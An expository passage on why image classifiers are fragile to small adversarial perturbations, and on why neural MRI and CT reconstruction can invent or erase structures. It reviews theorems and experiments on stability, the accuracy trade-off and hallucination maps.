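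These shared patterns may not deserve to be called features of cats and dogs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the patterns were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images. They describe the patterns as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This seems the most serious objection to the account, although a shortcut that works for every ordinary classifier is still enough to make them all vulnerable.

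Thesing, Antun and Hansen make a related conjecture in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) that networks generally learn "false structures" because these are simpler than the real ones, and so easier to find with limited data. For example, if every training picture of a fire truck has a small blue line in one corner, a network may learn to detect the line.

### Is high dimension enough?

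Some mathematicians argue that adversarial examples would exist whatever a network had learned. All possible images made of n numbers between 0 and 1 form a cube, which a flat boundary between bright and dark images can cut in half. The distance from a random point in the cube to this boundary has a standard deviation of 0.29, however large n is. With 150,528 numbers, the cube's diagonal is 388 long, yet more than 99.9% of its points lie within distance 1 of the boundary. This effect, called concentration of measure, holds roughly for any set that fills half the cube.

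*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) turns this into a theorem about every possible classifier. Suppose the images of a class have a probability density of at most U, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

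If the class is spread evenly over the cube, then U = 1, and the probability is over 99% for ε = 1. In an image of 150,528 numbers, a change of length 1 is less than one brightness level per number.

The theorem covers every classifier, including people. People don't have this problem, so one of the theorem's assumptions, the bound on U, must fail for photographs. The cube has volume 1, so a class confined to a volume V has a density of at least 1/V somewhere. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in an exponentially small volume.

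Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real images meet this condition by fitting a box around each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. A volume that small makes U so large that the theorem rules out nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random static. They had only 300 original photographs per class and added rotated, cropped and filtered copies, so the true volume is surely larger, but it would have to be about a thousand orders of magnitude larger for the theorem to give a useful limit. A small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be well separated, and nobody knows how to check that separation for photographs.

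Their attacks on the same images at several resolutions also suggest that the size of the change needed depends on the task as well as the dimension. Going from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels multiplies the count of numbers in each image by 39. If a change of fixed total length were always enough to alter the answer, as it is for evenly spread classes, the mean squared change per number would fall by the same factor. For ordinary ResNet-50 networks, it fell about 8-fold when they classified photographs of food and about 130-fold when they identified which AI generator had made an image.

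### Fragile before any training

Networks with random weights already have adversarial examples. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), three earlier papers proved this for fully connected networks, under progressively weaker assumptions about the networks' width. Daniely and Mehalel extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and have long been the standard design for image classifiers.

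They consider a network with Gaussian random weights that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. The proof has three main parts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at the given image is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the image has length at least C.
3. Within distance 2a/C of the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

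Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. A longer argument shows that a single gradient step is enough with probability at least 95%. For a typical image x with n numbers, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√n, which is essentially the smallest possible. When n is 150,528, 1/√n is about a quarter of one per cent.

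The theorem applies only to networks with a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too much, and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU but not smooth versions of it. More fundamentally, it describes untrained networks, whose answers mean nothing, and training can change a network's sensitivity a great deal. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 0.7% at 8/255. The same architecture reached 61.6% after adversarial training, or training on images altered by an attack. The theorem explains why networks start out fragile, but not why they are still fragile after ordinary training.

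### Where gradient descent ends up

Training might leave networks fragile because gradient descent favours fragile solutions even when robust ones fit the data equally well. This is easiest to see with m training examples x₁, …, x_m that are all at right angles to one another and have length √d, with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1. On a linear classifier with the usual losses, gradient descent heads towards the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here those weights are

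w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_mx_m)/d,

which have length √(m/d). Every training example is therefore only √(d/m) from the boundary. With 10,000 examples, that is one hundredth of an example's own length, and the same change works for every example in a class.

A much more robust network fits the same data. It has one ReLU neuron per example:

f(x) = (2/d)·[y₁·ReLU(x₁·x − d/2) + … + y_m·ReLU(x_m·x − d/2)].

At each training example, only that example's neuron is active and the output is exactly yᵢ. A change to the input shorter than √d/2 cannot switch that neuron off or switch another on, so this network tolerates changes 50 times as long as the linear classifier does.

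Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that when training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, gradient methods can produce fragile ReLU networks with one hidden layer, even though robust ones exist.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a standard architecture, to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel on this task. After fitting 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, the ResNet-18 changed its answer on almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. Gilmer and colleagues saw something similar when further training damaged their perfect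 sphere classifier.

The proof shows that gradient descent can miss a robust network, but not that this happens with photographs, which are far from meeting its conditions. In one step, the effect vanishes unless the largest overlap (inner product) between any two training examples is less than their squared length divided by the number of examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that limit is 0.002% of the squared length, and real photographs overlap far more.

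### Features that share directions

A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can still represent 100 features by giving them overlapping directions, despite some interference between them, if most are absent from any given image. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks call this superposition.

An attacker can exploit overlap between feature directions. Suppose 99 features each overlap a target feature's direction by 0.2. An ordinary image activates only a few of them, so the target's value hardly changes. An attacker who raises all 99 by 0.05 raises the target by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up, but here the changes are to features in a hidden layer instead of pixels.

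In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network represents. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per neuron, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per neuron.

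In real networks, nobody can yet set the amount of superposition or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time, on several versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in the more robust versions. An iterated attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

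They take the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But reconstruction could also improve because adversarial training makes the network drop its fragile features, as the account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests. The autoencoder would then have fewer features to represent, whether or not their directions overlap.

Superposition also can't be the whole cause. A linear classifier that works directly on pixels has no hidden layer in which features could share directions, yet Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one almost every time. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports similar experiments on toy models and vision transformers. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but doesn't claim that it is necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*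 (2026) cautions that the formula for the attack doesn't establish that superposition is the source.

### The region a network assigns to a class

The images that Salvatore and colleagues made from random static are samples from the region of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Each step of their method slightly raises the logarithm of the class's probability and keeps every number in the image between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the image enters the region.

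They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

The participation ratio equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and D if it is spread evenly across all D dimensions. The figure of 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is a participation ratio, and the same measure gives about 10 for natural images of one class. The figure of 20 for natural images comes from another method, which uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours and gives at least 500 dimensions for the network's regions. With CLIP, the region for a string of gibberish had as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

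Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must pass close to every image. In support, they calculate the distance from a random point in the cube to an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so the first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second covers how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid in the other directions. With radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a real network's region, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a few dimensions to about 50 for all 3,072.

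This supports the argument less than it seems to. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7, about four times the longest change that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. The result also depends on the radius as much as on the dimension. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 has an expected squared distance of 468, not much less than the 512 between two random points.

They also tested the idea on 18 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and static had to be changed more to reach them. Even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions. Nearly all the samples looked like static, but a few from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

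The correlation may partly come from the sampling method. If a network is fragile, a small change to static is enough to produce a confident classification, so the samples are still almost pure static, which fills all 3,072 dimensions evenly. Static has to change much more before a robust network classifies it as a horse, and the samples become more alike in the process. The high dimension would then result from the nearby boundary rather than cause it. A fairer test would keep moving the samples around inside the region after they reach it.

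One of the 18 networks also fits the theory badly. Its robust accuracy was 43.2%, but its region for frogs had a participation ratio of 3,016, barely below that of a network with no robustness.

The comparison to people also has a problem. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after slight noise is added in any direction, so the set of images that people would call cats has, strictly speaking, all 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs are only a small part of that set. At present the dimension looks more like a useful summary of how fragile a network is than an explanation of it.

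### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts are compatible. A network can be fragile before training begins, the data can contain fragile features, gradient descent can favour them, and a crowded layer can make them easier to disturb. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features respond to small patterns that accompany visible ones, which would make the distinction between fragile and robust features less sharp. Only the strong geometric account, under which no classifier could be robust, conflicts with the others, and measurements of the volumes of image classes have undermined it.

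Researchers can find out how much each cause contributes by changing one and holding the others fixed. Ilyas and colleagues changed the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They intended the new images to keep only the features that the robust network used. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, ordinary training on these images gave a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a perturbation size of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for the original images. The architecture and the optimiser therefore can't be solely responsible.

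At 8/255, however, the figure was only 2.0%. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had again learned fragile features, even from the cleaned images. The data don't fully determine which features a network learns, so the bias of gradient descent may also influence the result.

They also changed the optimiser while keeping the data the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and made attacks that exploit one network's quirks much rarer. But it did not make the features that networks share harder to disturb. The smallest change that disturbed them had an average length of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. At 8/255, robust accuracy stayed below 1%.

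The explanations also differ in whether they account for transfer, where a change that fools one network also fools another. The proofs for untrained networks give no reason to expect transfer, because two networks with independent random weights have almost unrelated gradients. But in Nakkiran's tests, ordinary attacks on trained networks transferred about half the time, which suggests that transfer comes from something the networks learned from their shared data.

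Superposition and fragile features are the hardest explanations to tell apart. If superposition is the main cause, a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own direction should be robust without adversarial training. It should stay vulnerable if fragile features are the main cause, because those features would still help it predict the labels. Nobody can yet count the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can run this test only on toy models.

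## How does a network put structures into a scan that the patient does not have?

A fast medical scan often records too little data to determine the image, so the reconstruction method has to fill in the rest. A network does this using patterns from its training images. The result is usually a better picture than older methods give, but the network can also add a structure that the patient doesn't have or remove a real one. Misclassifying a clear photograph of a cat is a different kind of error, because the photograph contains everything needed to label it and the classifier could in principle have got it right.

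*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines a hallucination as content that the reconstruction method introduced or greatly amplified, that looks meaningful rather than like noise, and that the measurements don't justify. Other reconstruction errors, such as ordinary blur, don't count as hallucinations.

### What the scanner leaves out

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't record pixels. Every image is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad stripes to very fine ones, and the scanner measures how strong each pattern is. A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much each ray weakens on the way. In both cases a computer has to work backwards from the measurements to the image, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. They write

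y = Ax + e,

where x is the list of pixel values, y the list of measurements and e the noise. A is the forward operator, which turns an image into the measurements that the scanner would take of it.

A full MRI scan is slow, so hospitals shorten it by skipping many of the wave patterns, which is called undersampling. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, and a scanner that takes a quarter of the measurements provides only 16,384 equations. The null space of A, which is the set of images d with Ad = 0, then has 49,152 dimensions. It contains every image built only from skipped patterns, and adding any of these to the patient's image does not change the measurements.

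To choose among the images that fit the measurements, a method needs a prior, an assumption about what such images usually look like. Older methods use assumptions that people wrote down, for example that an image has few sharp edges. A network learns its prior from pairs of undersampled measurements and full scans.

### A scanner with two pixels

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of an image's two pixels. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the reading 1, and their difference, (1, −1), lies in the scanner's null space. A method that recovers (1, 0) exactly must output (1, 0) whenever the reading is 1. If the image is actually (0, 1), that output shows a bright spot in the wrong place, and its error is √2, or about 1.41. A method that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for this reading has an error of about 0.71 on each image, and no method can have a smaller error on both.

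The input 1 has two correct outputs, but a function gives only one output for each input. There is therefore no correct function to approximate, so the universal approximation theorem doesn't help. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that no method can have an average error below half the average distance between images that share the same measurements, and larger networks don't change this.

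Training resolves the ambiguity in favour of common images. Suppose that 90% of the training images are (1, 0) and 10% are (0, 1). The output with the smallest average squared error is the average image, (0.9, 0.1). Its distance is 0.14 from the common image and 1.27 from the rare one. If the rare image shows a tumour, the network almost erases it because this minimises the training error. The rare image was in the training set, so this is an in-distribution failure.

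Generative networks avoid the grey average by producing an image that looks real, but this makes them less accurate. If the two images are equally common, a method that picks one at random has an average squared error of 1, compared with 0.5 for the output (0.5, 0.5). *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the error. If a method's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from real images, this uncertainty is at least twice the minimum that the measurements impose.

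Suppose the scanner also takes a second reading, equal to 0.01 times the first pixel minus the second. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the readings (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). The null space now contains only the zero image, so a method can recover both images exactly. But the readings are only 0.02 apart, while the images are 1.41 apart, so such a method amplifies some changes in the readings about 71-fold. With the exact inverse, noise of 0.01 in the second reading changes each pixel by 0.5, which can turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5).

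In this version the universal approximation theorem applies, since a continuous function maps the readings to the images. But a network that approximates this function closely shares its sensitivity to noise. Mathematicians call a problem with this sensitivity ill-conditioned. Real scanners often have both weaknesses, since some image components don't affect the readings and others affect them too weakly to be useful.

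### Mapping the invented part

An ordinary error map, which subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, mixes errors from the prior with errors from noise or a badly modelled scanner. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, separate them by splitting each image into two parts. The measurement component is the part that the scanner registers well enough to recover stably. The null component is everything else, including parts whose trace is too faint. Their procedure has five steps:

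1. Compute the image that the measurements determine by themselves, with a null component of zero. For undersampled MRI, this means setting the skipped wave patterns to zero and converting the rest back into pixels.
2. Split the method's reconstruction into its measurement component and its null component, and find the null component of the true image.
3. Subtract the image from step 1 from the reconstruction's measurement component. This gives the measurement-space hallucination map, which shows where the method departed from what the scanner recorded.
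4. Subtract the true null component from the reconstructed one, and set the result to zero at any pixel where the reconstructed null component is zero. This gives the null-space hallucination map.
5. Process the null-space map to keep only structures that matter for a particular task, such as finding lesions.

In the one-reading version of the two-pixel scanner, suppose the true image is (0, 1) and the method outputs (1, 0). Both have the measurement component (0.5, 0.5), so without noise the first map is empty. The true image's null component is (−0.5, 0.5) and the output's is (0.5, −0.5), so the second map is (1, −1), which is the whole error. If the method outputs (0.5, 0.5) instead, its null component is zero and both maps are empty, although the error is still 0.71. By this definition, a method that adds nothing to the measurement component can't hallucinate, even if its image is poor.

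Unlike step 3, step 4 requires the true image. Researchers can therefore compute the null-space map in experiments, where they have the full scan, but a hospital can't compute it for a patient who had only the fast scan.

Bhadra and colleagues tried the maps on simulated MRI scans of the brain with threefold undersampling. They trained a U-Net, a network design widely used for medical images, on 2,500 images of adult brains to turn the image from step 1 into the full scan. They compared the U-Net with two methods that use no training images. The first finds an image that fits the measurements and has little total variation, which means few and small changes between neighbouring pixels. The second, called deep image prior, fits an untrained network to the measurements of a single scan.

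The test images were 69 adult scans like those in the training set and 69 scans from a study of children with epilepsy, taken on different scanners. Bhadra and colleagues kept only the strongest connected regions of each null-space map. Within these regions, they measured structural similarity to the true image (identical images score 1). The table gives the medians.

| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
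|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Paediatric | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net clearly did best on adult scans, which were familiar and where its trained prior helped a great deal. In one example, it recovered fine structures that the other two methods smoothed away. On the children's scans, which were unfamiliar, the prior hardly helped and the U-Net lost its advantage. In one of these images, it also produced distinct false structures that the other methods did not.

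The scores compare the methods only roughly. The filter keeps the strongest 5% of each method's map, however small the errors are, so the scores come from different parts of the image. The maps also count oversmoothing as hallucination if the method put anything in the null component, though a stricter definition would not.

The maps did separate one kind of error well. Bhadra and colleagues disturbed the test measurements to imitate an imperfect model of the scanner, which produced a false structure in all three reconstructions of one scan. The structure appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the filtered null-space map, which correctly indicates that no prior caused it. However, *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) reports that these maps missed some distorted regions, as did its own method.

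### How a detail moves from one scan to another

The maps show where a prior went wrong. Gottschling and colleagues prove that some such errors are unavoidable. Their first theorem concerns detail transfer. Let x be an image and d a detail, such as a small lesion, that leaves almost no trace in the measurements, so that ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ for some small δ. Let Ψ be any reconstruction method whose output never changes by more than L times the change in the measurements. If Ψ recovers the image with the detail, x + d, to within δ, then for any noise e no larger than δ,

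‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

In other words, the method also shows the detail when the patient doesn't have it.

The bound follows from comparing the outputs for two measurements, Ax + e and A(x + d). The measurements differ by e − Ad, which has length at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. By assumption, the output for A(x + d) is within δ of x + d, and adding the two distances gives the bound. The same argument with the images swapped shows that a method that is accurate on healthy tissue will remove the detail from the scan of a patient who has it.

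A stable method can still hallucinate. The proof relies on stability, because when two different patients produce similar measurements, a stable method must output similar images for both. In the extreme case, a method ignores the measurements and always outputs the same picture of a brain with a tumour. This method is perfectly stable (L = 0), yet it hallucinates a tumour in every healthy patient. It would get a perfect score on a test that only perturbs the measurements and checks whether the output changes.

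To demonstrate detail transfer, Gottschling and colleagues trained a U-Net on about 1,200 brain scans, using only 20% of the measurements. They inserted two details into one training image: a Mickey Mouse figure designed to lie in the null space, and a thumb that left a clear trace in the measurements. Given measurements of the same brain without either detail, the network produced an image with Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a second experiment, the training data for a CT network included one image containing the word "SIAM", designed to leave a faint trace in the measurements. The network's reconstruction of the same image without the word then included "SIAM".

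These demonstrations confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it matters. The figure was artificial, and the researchers tested the network on the same brain that had contained it in training. A real lesion usually leaves some trace in the measurements, and another patient's brain would produce different ones. The theorem applies only to the part of a detail that the scanner barely detects.

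### Why a good test score doesn't exclude it

A second theorem extends the argument from one image to a collection. Suppose a method recovers every image in a finite list to within δ, and a detail d has a trace no larger than δ/(4L). Then the list can be extended in infinitely many ways to a larger collection on which the method hallucinates with probability at least 1 − q, where q is an upper bound on the chance that a new image drawn from the collection is on the list. In practice a new scan almost never matches an old one, so q would be close to zero.

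The proof constructs such a collection by taking one image x′ from the list and adding many variants of the form x′ + c(d + h), where c is a complex number of absolute value 1 (MRI images can have complex pixel values) and h is a tiny image that leaves a small trace in the measurements. All the variants have nearly the same measurements as x′, so a method with constant L outputs something close to x′ for each of them, without the detail d.

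The list may include the test set as well as the training set, so the method can do well on both and still fail on nearly all new images from the collection. This differs from overfitting, where a network does well on its training data but badly on test data. Gottschling and colleagues call the failures in-distribution hallucinations because the new images belong to the collection.

The summary "overperformance implies hallucinations" overstates the theorem, which shows that such collections exist but not that brain scans form one. The collection in the proof consists of the listed images plus near-copies of one of them, so it does not resemble a population of patients. No finite set of good results rules out failure elsewhere, just as 1,000 random samples can miss the narrow spike.

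Gottschling and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that is given the collection can avoid these hallucinations. The algorithm computes c from the tiny traces, which identifies the exact image, and then outputs a network that always returns that image. The method requires noise-free measurements and a complete description of the possible images, which no hospital has.

### Accuracy against stability

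A method can avoid detail transfer by reacting strongly to faint traces. It then recovers both the image with the detail and the image without it, like the method that recovers both two-pixel images from two readings. But it becomes unstable, as a third theorem shows. Suppose that a continuous method recovers two images x and x′ to within η, and that their measurements differ by at most η. The outputs then differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η, so near Ax the method amplifies some change in the measurements by a factor of at least

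(‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η.

For the two-pixel images, with η = 0.02, this factor is about 69, slightly below the exact value of 71. The instability gets worse as η gets smaller.

A classifier for photographs that is both accurate and stable presumably exists. But no method for reconstructing undersampled scans can be stable and also accurate on two clearly different images that produce nearly the same measurements.

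Instability leads to hallucinations too. If the noise happens to equal A(x′ − x), the measurements of x become those of x′, and the method shows x′. A continuous method produces a similar image for all noise close to this, so random noise has a probability above zero of producing the false image. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "are not rare events", but a probability above zero could still be one in a trillion. They also give a version of the result in which the probability is close to 1, but it uses noise whose average is already the harmful change. Better evidence comes from one of their experiments, in which ordinary random noise made a published network erase a feature from a heart scan, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

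In another experiment, Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on 25,000 images of ellipses, using about 17% of the measurements. One network trained without noise, one with a little noise and one with a lot. They then tested the networks on an image with inserted text, which none of them had seen in training. The first two networks reproduced the text accurately, but the third did not. Under the most harmful noise that a search could find, the third network was the most stable and the first the least. Adding noise to the training measurements therefore improves stability, but it makes the network worse at reproducing details that the scanner records faintly.

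Older methods that assume the image is sparse (has few nonzero coefficients in a suitable representation) can avoid the trade-off, but only if any two sufficiently sparse images give clearly different measurements. Then, if x and x + d are both sparse and their measurements nearly agree, d must be small, so there is no large detail to transfer. Without this condition, sparsity does not help. The two-pixel images, for example, each have only one nonzero pixel, but their sums are the same.

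Checking a reconstruction against the measurements doesn't solve the problem either, because the check catches only errors that would change the measurements. Both two-pixel images match the reading of 1 exactly, so both pass the check.

### The smallest error any method must risk

Gottschling and colleagues give conditions under which hallucinations must occur. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions and bounds the size of the false details. It allows nonlinear scanners, so the forward operator becomes a function f and the measurements are f(x) + e, with noise e smaller than ε.

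Under this definition, a method hallucinates a detail d on an image x if three conditions hold. First, x + d is realistic, meaning it belongs to the set of possible true images. Second, for every noise vector in some set, the output is within a distance η of x + d and at least η from x. Third, for at least one of those noise vectors, the output is exactly x + d.

Their main theorem covers methods whose outputs are realistic and consistent, meaning they would reproduce the measurements to within the noise level. If η is at most half the size of d, such a method hallucinates d on x if and only if it is accurate on x + d for a correspondingly shifted set of noise vectors. "Accurate" means that the error is at most η for every noise vector in that set and zero for at least one.

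The proof mainly consists of writing the same measurements in two ways:

f(x) + e = f(x + d) + e′, where e′ = e − (f(x + d) − f(x)).

The method receives only the total, so outputting x + d for a patient with image x is the same event as being accurate on x + d. An output within η of x + d is at least ‖d‖ − η from x, which is at least η. A researcher can test the condition without knowing the true image by running the method on measurements simulated from its own output, but someone still has to judge whether the image without the detail is realistic.

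Consistency also limits which details a method can hallucinate. The measurements f(x) and f(x + d) must both lie within ε of what the scanner recorded, so they can differ by at most 2ε. If a false detail changes the measurements by more than 2ε, the reconstructed image will not match the recorded measurements to within ε, and a computer can detect the mismatch.

To bound the size of the error, Iagaru and colleagues consider the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that could have produced the given measurements. Its diameter D is the largest distance between two of these images. If two images are that far apart, the distances from any output to each of them add up to at least D, so a method's error is at least D/2 on one of them. If a method's output is realistic and consistent with the measurements, its error is at most D, because the output and the true image are both in the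 feasible set.

If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only realistic images, the scanner that measures only the sum has D = 1.41, so every method risks an error of at least 0.71. The output (0.5, 0.5) achieves this minimum but isn't realistic. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method with realistic outputs must hallucinate on some images if it is very stable, or if it is consistent and gives nearly the same image each time. For every size below D/2, the method hallucinates at that size on some image in the feasible set. Training with noise therefore doesn't protect against hallucinations as long as the outputs still look real.

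With the second reading, the two images give readings 0.02 apart. If the noise is always below 0.01, no reading fits both images, so D is zero and a perfect method exists. Once the noise can exceed 0.01, some readings fit both, and D jumps to 1.41.

### Estimating the bound from data

Nobody can list all realistic brain scans, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate D from a collection of examples. For each set of measurements, their first algorithm marks every example image that could have produced them, given the allowed noise. The second finds the largest distance between any two images marked for the same measurements. The estimate can be too low but not too high, since a larger collection might contain a more distant pair. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it converges to D as the number of examples grows, as long as the sampling eventually reaches every part of the set of realistic images.

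The researchers first tested the theory on handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced from 28 by 28 to 12 by 12 pixels. They trained three networks to restore the originals, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The closest reduced images were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of this size can make different digits fit the same reduced image. The network trained without noise reconstructed 100 test digits almost perfectly, even the 1s, 3s and 4s, which were missing from its training data. The network with noise of 0.3 hallucinated on some digits, and the one with 0.6 did so more often and more severely. The researchers counted hallucinations by eye and found some cases ambiguous, but the order of the three networks matches the theory.

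The automatic search failed on real brain scans. Among more than 16,500 slices from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data, no two had measurements so close that noise alone could explain the difference. Even thousands of scans are far too few to find such pairs by chance, so this result doesn't mean that D is small.

Iagaru and colleagues made pairs of scans by hand that looked different but gave nearly the same measurements. They took a detail from one scan, removed the part that the scanner would register, and blended the remainder into another scan. With eightfold undersampling, they could add blood vessels, remove them, or add a cyst near the centre of the brain, and the results still looked realistic. A U-Net's reconstructions showed none of these changes. Any stable method would also miss them, because the measurements had barely changed. So much of a cyst can lie in the null space,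 the part of an image that the scanner does not register, that what remains still looks like a cyst. Removing the registered part of a larger mass altered it considerably, so a method consistent with the measurements could not have invented or lost the original mass.

The same procedure could help a radiologist check one detail of a reconstruction, provided that the forward operator is linear and known. If a pasted lesion still looks real without the part that the scanner registers, the scan can't show whether the patient has it. If what remains no longer looks like a lesion, the radiologist can trust the reconstruction on that detail.

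A numerical test used 2,000 pairs of images made by swapping the ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, between scans. In the 1,686 pairs that remained after filtering, the larger of the U-Net's two errors was rarely as low as half the distance between the images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. The filter removed, among others, pairs whose reconstructions differed too much, so the remaining pairs were the ones most likely to fit the theory. Each estimate of D also came from only two images, and the U-Net's error sometimes exceeded that estimate.

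The search worked much better on satellite photographs, because Iagaru and colleagues could cut 179 images into more than 160,000 small patches and compare those. A generative network's errors on these patches were often close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that it was producing something near the average of the possible patches. Averages look blurred, so the network's accuracy came with a loss of sharpness.

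The diameter D depends on the scanner, the noise and the set of realistic images, but not on the network, so additional measurements can reduce it but a better network can't. These measurements can come from a longer scan or from other types of MRI scan, since doctors often order several types for the same patient. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests reconstructing the different types together so that each helps to determine the others, but warns that features can leak from one type of scan into another.

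## How often do invented structures appear in scans, and can they be detected?

Some false details are unavoidable when a scanner records too little data, but the theorems don't establish how often they appear in real scans. This already matters for ordinary patients, because hospitals use commercial networks to shorten scans. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) describes AI acceleration as applicable to practically every type of MRI scan, body region and disease. Measuring the frequency directly would require scanning many patients twice, once quickly and once in full, and having doctors check every difference. Researchers have mostly measured easier things, such as how readily a network can be made to fail.

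### Three stability tests

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks in three ways. In the first test, they searched for a small change r to an image x that alters the network's output as much as possible. If f is the network, A the forward operator and y = Ax the measurements, the search tries to make

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

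large while keeping ‖r‖ small. In the second test, they added a small but clearly visible detail to the image, such as a playing-card symbol or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether it survived reconstruction. In the third, they gave the network more measurements than it had trained on, which ought to improve the picture.

The table summarises the results. The percentages give the share of the full MRI measurements that each network trained on, and a dash marks a result that the main article doesn't describe.

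| Network | Scan | Tiny chosen change | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, 60% | Severe damage | Preserved | Can't use them |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, 33% | Severe damage | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15% | Severe damage | Partly degraded | No better |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Moderate instability | – | Worse image |
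| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | Lost | Much worse image |

Ell 50 was trained only on pictures of ellipses, so its failure to reproduce letters is unsurprising. Deep MRI reproduced symbols and text that were absent from its training data, yet a change too small to see produced false features in its image of a heart. Antun and colleagues found that networks that were very stable in one of the first two tests tended to be very unstable in the other, as we would expect from the trade-off between accuracy and stability.

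The smallest changes may be the most dangerous because they can leave an image that looks physically possible, as the smallest change to the heart scan did. The largest change distorted the image so badly that a doctor would have rejected it. With AUTOMAP, the damage resembled ordinary MRI noise, and a small heart symbol in the brain image gradually disappeared into it.

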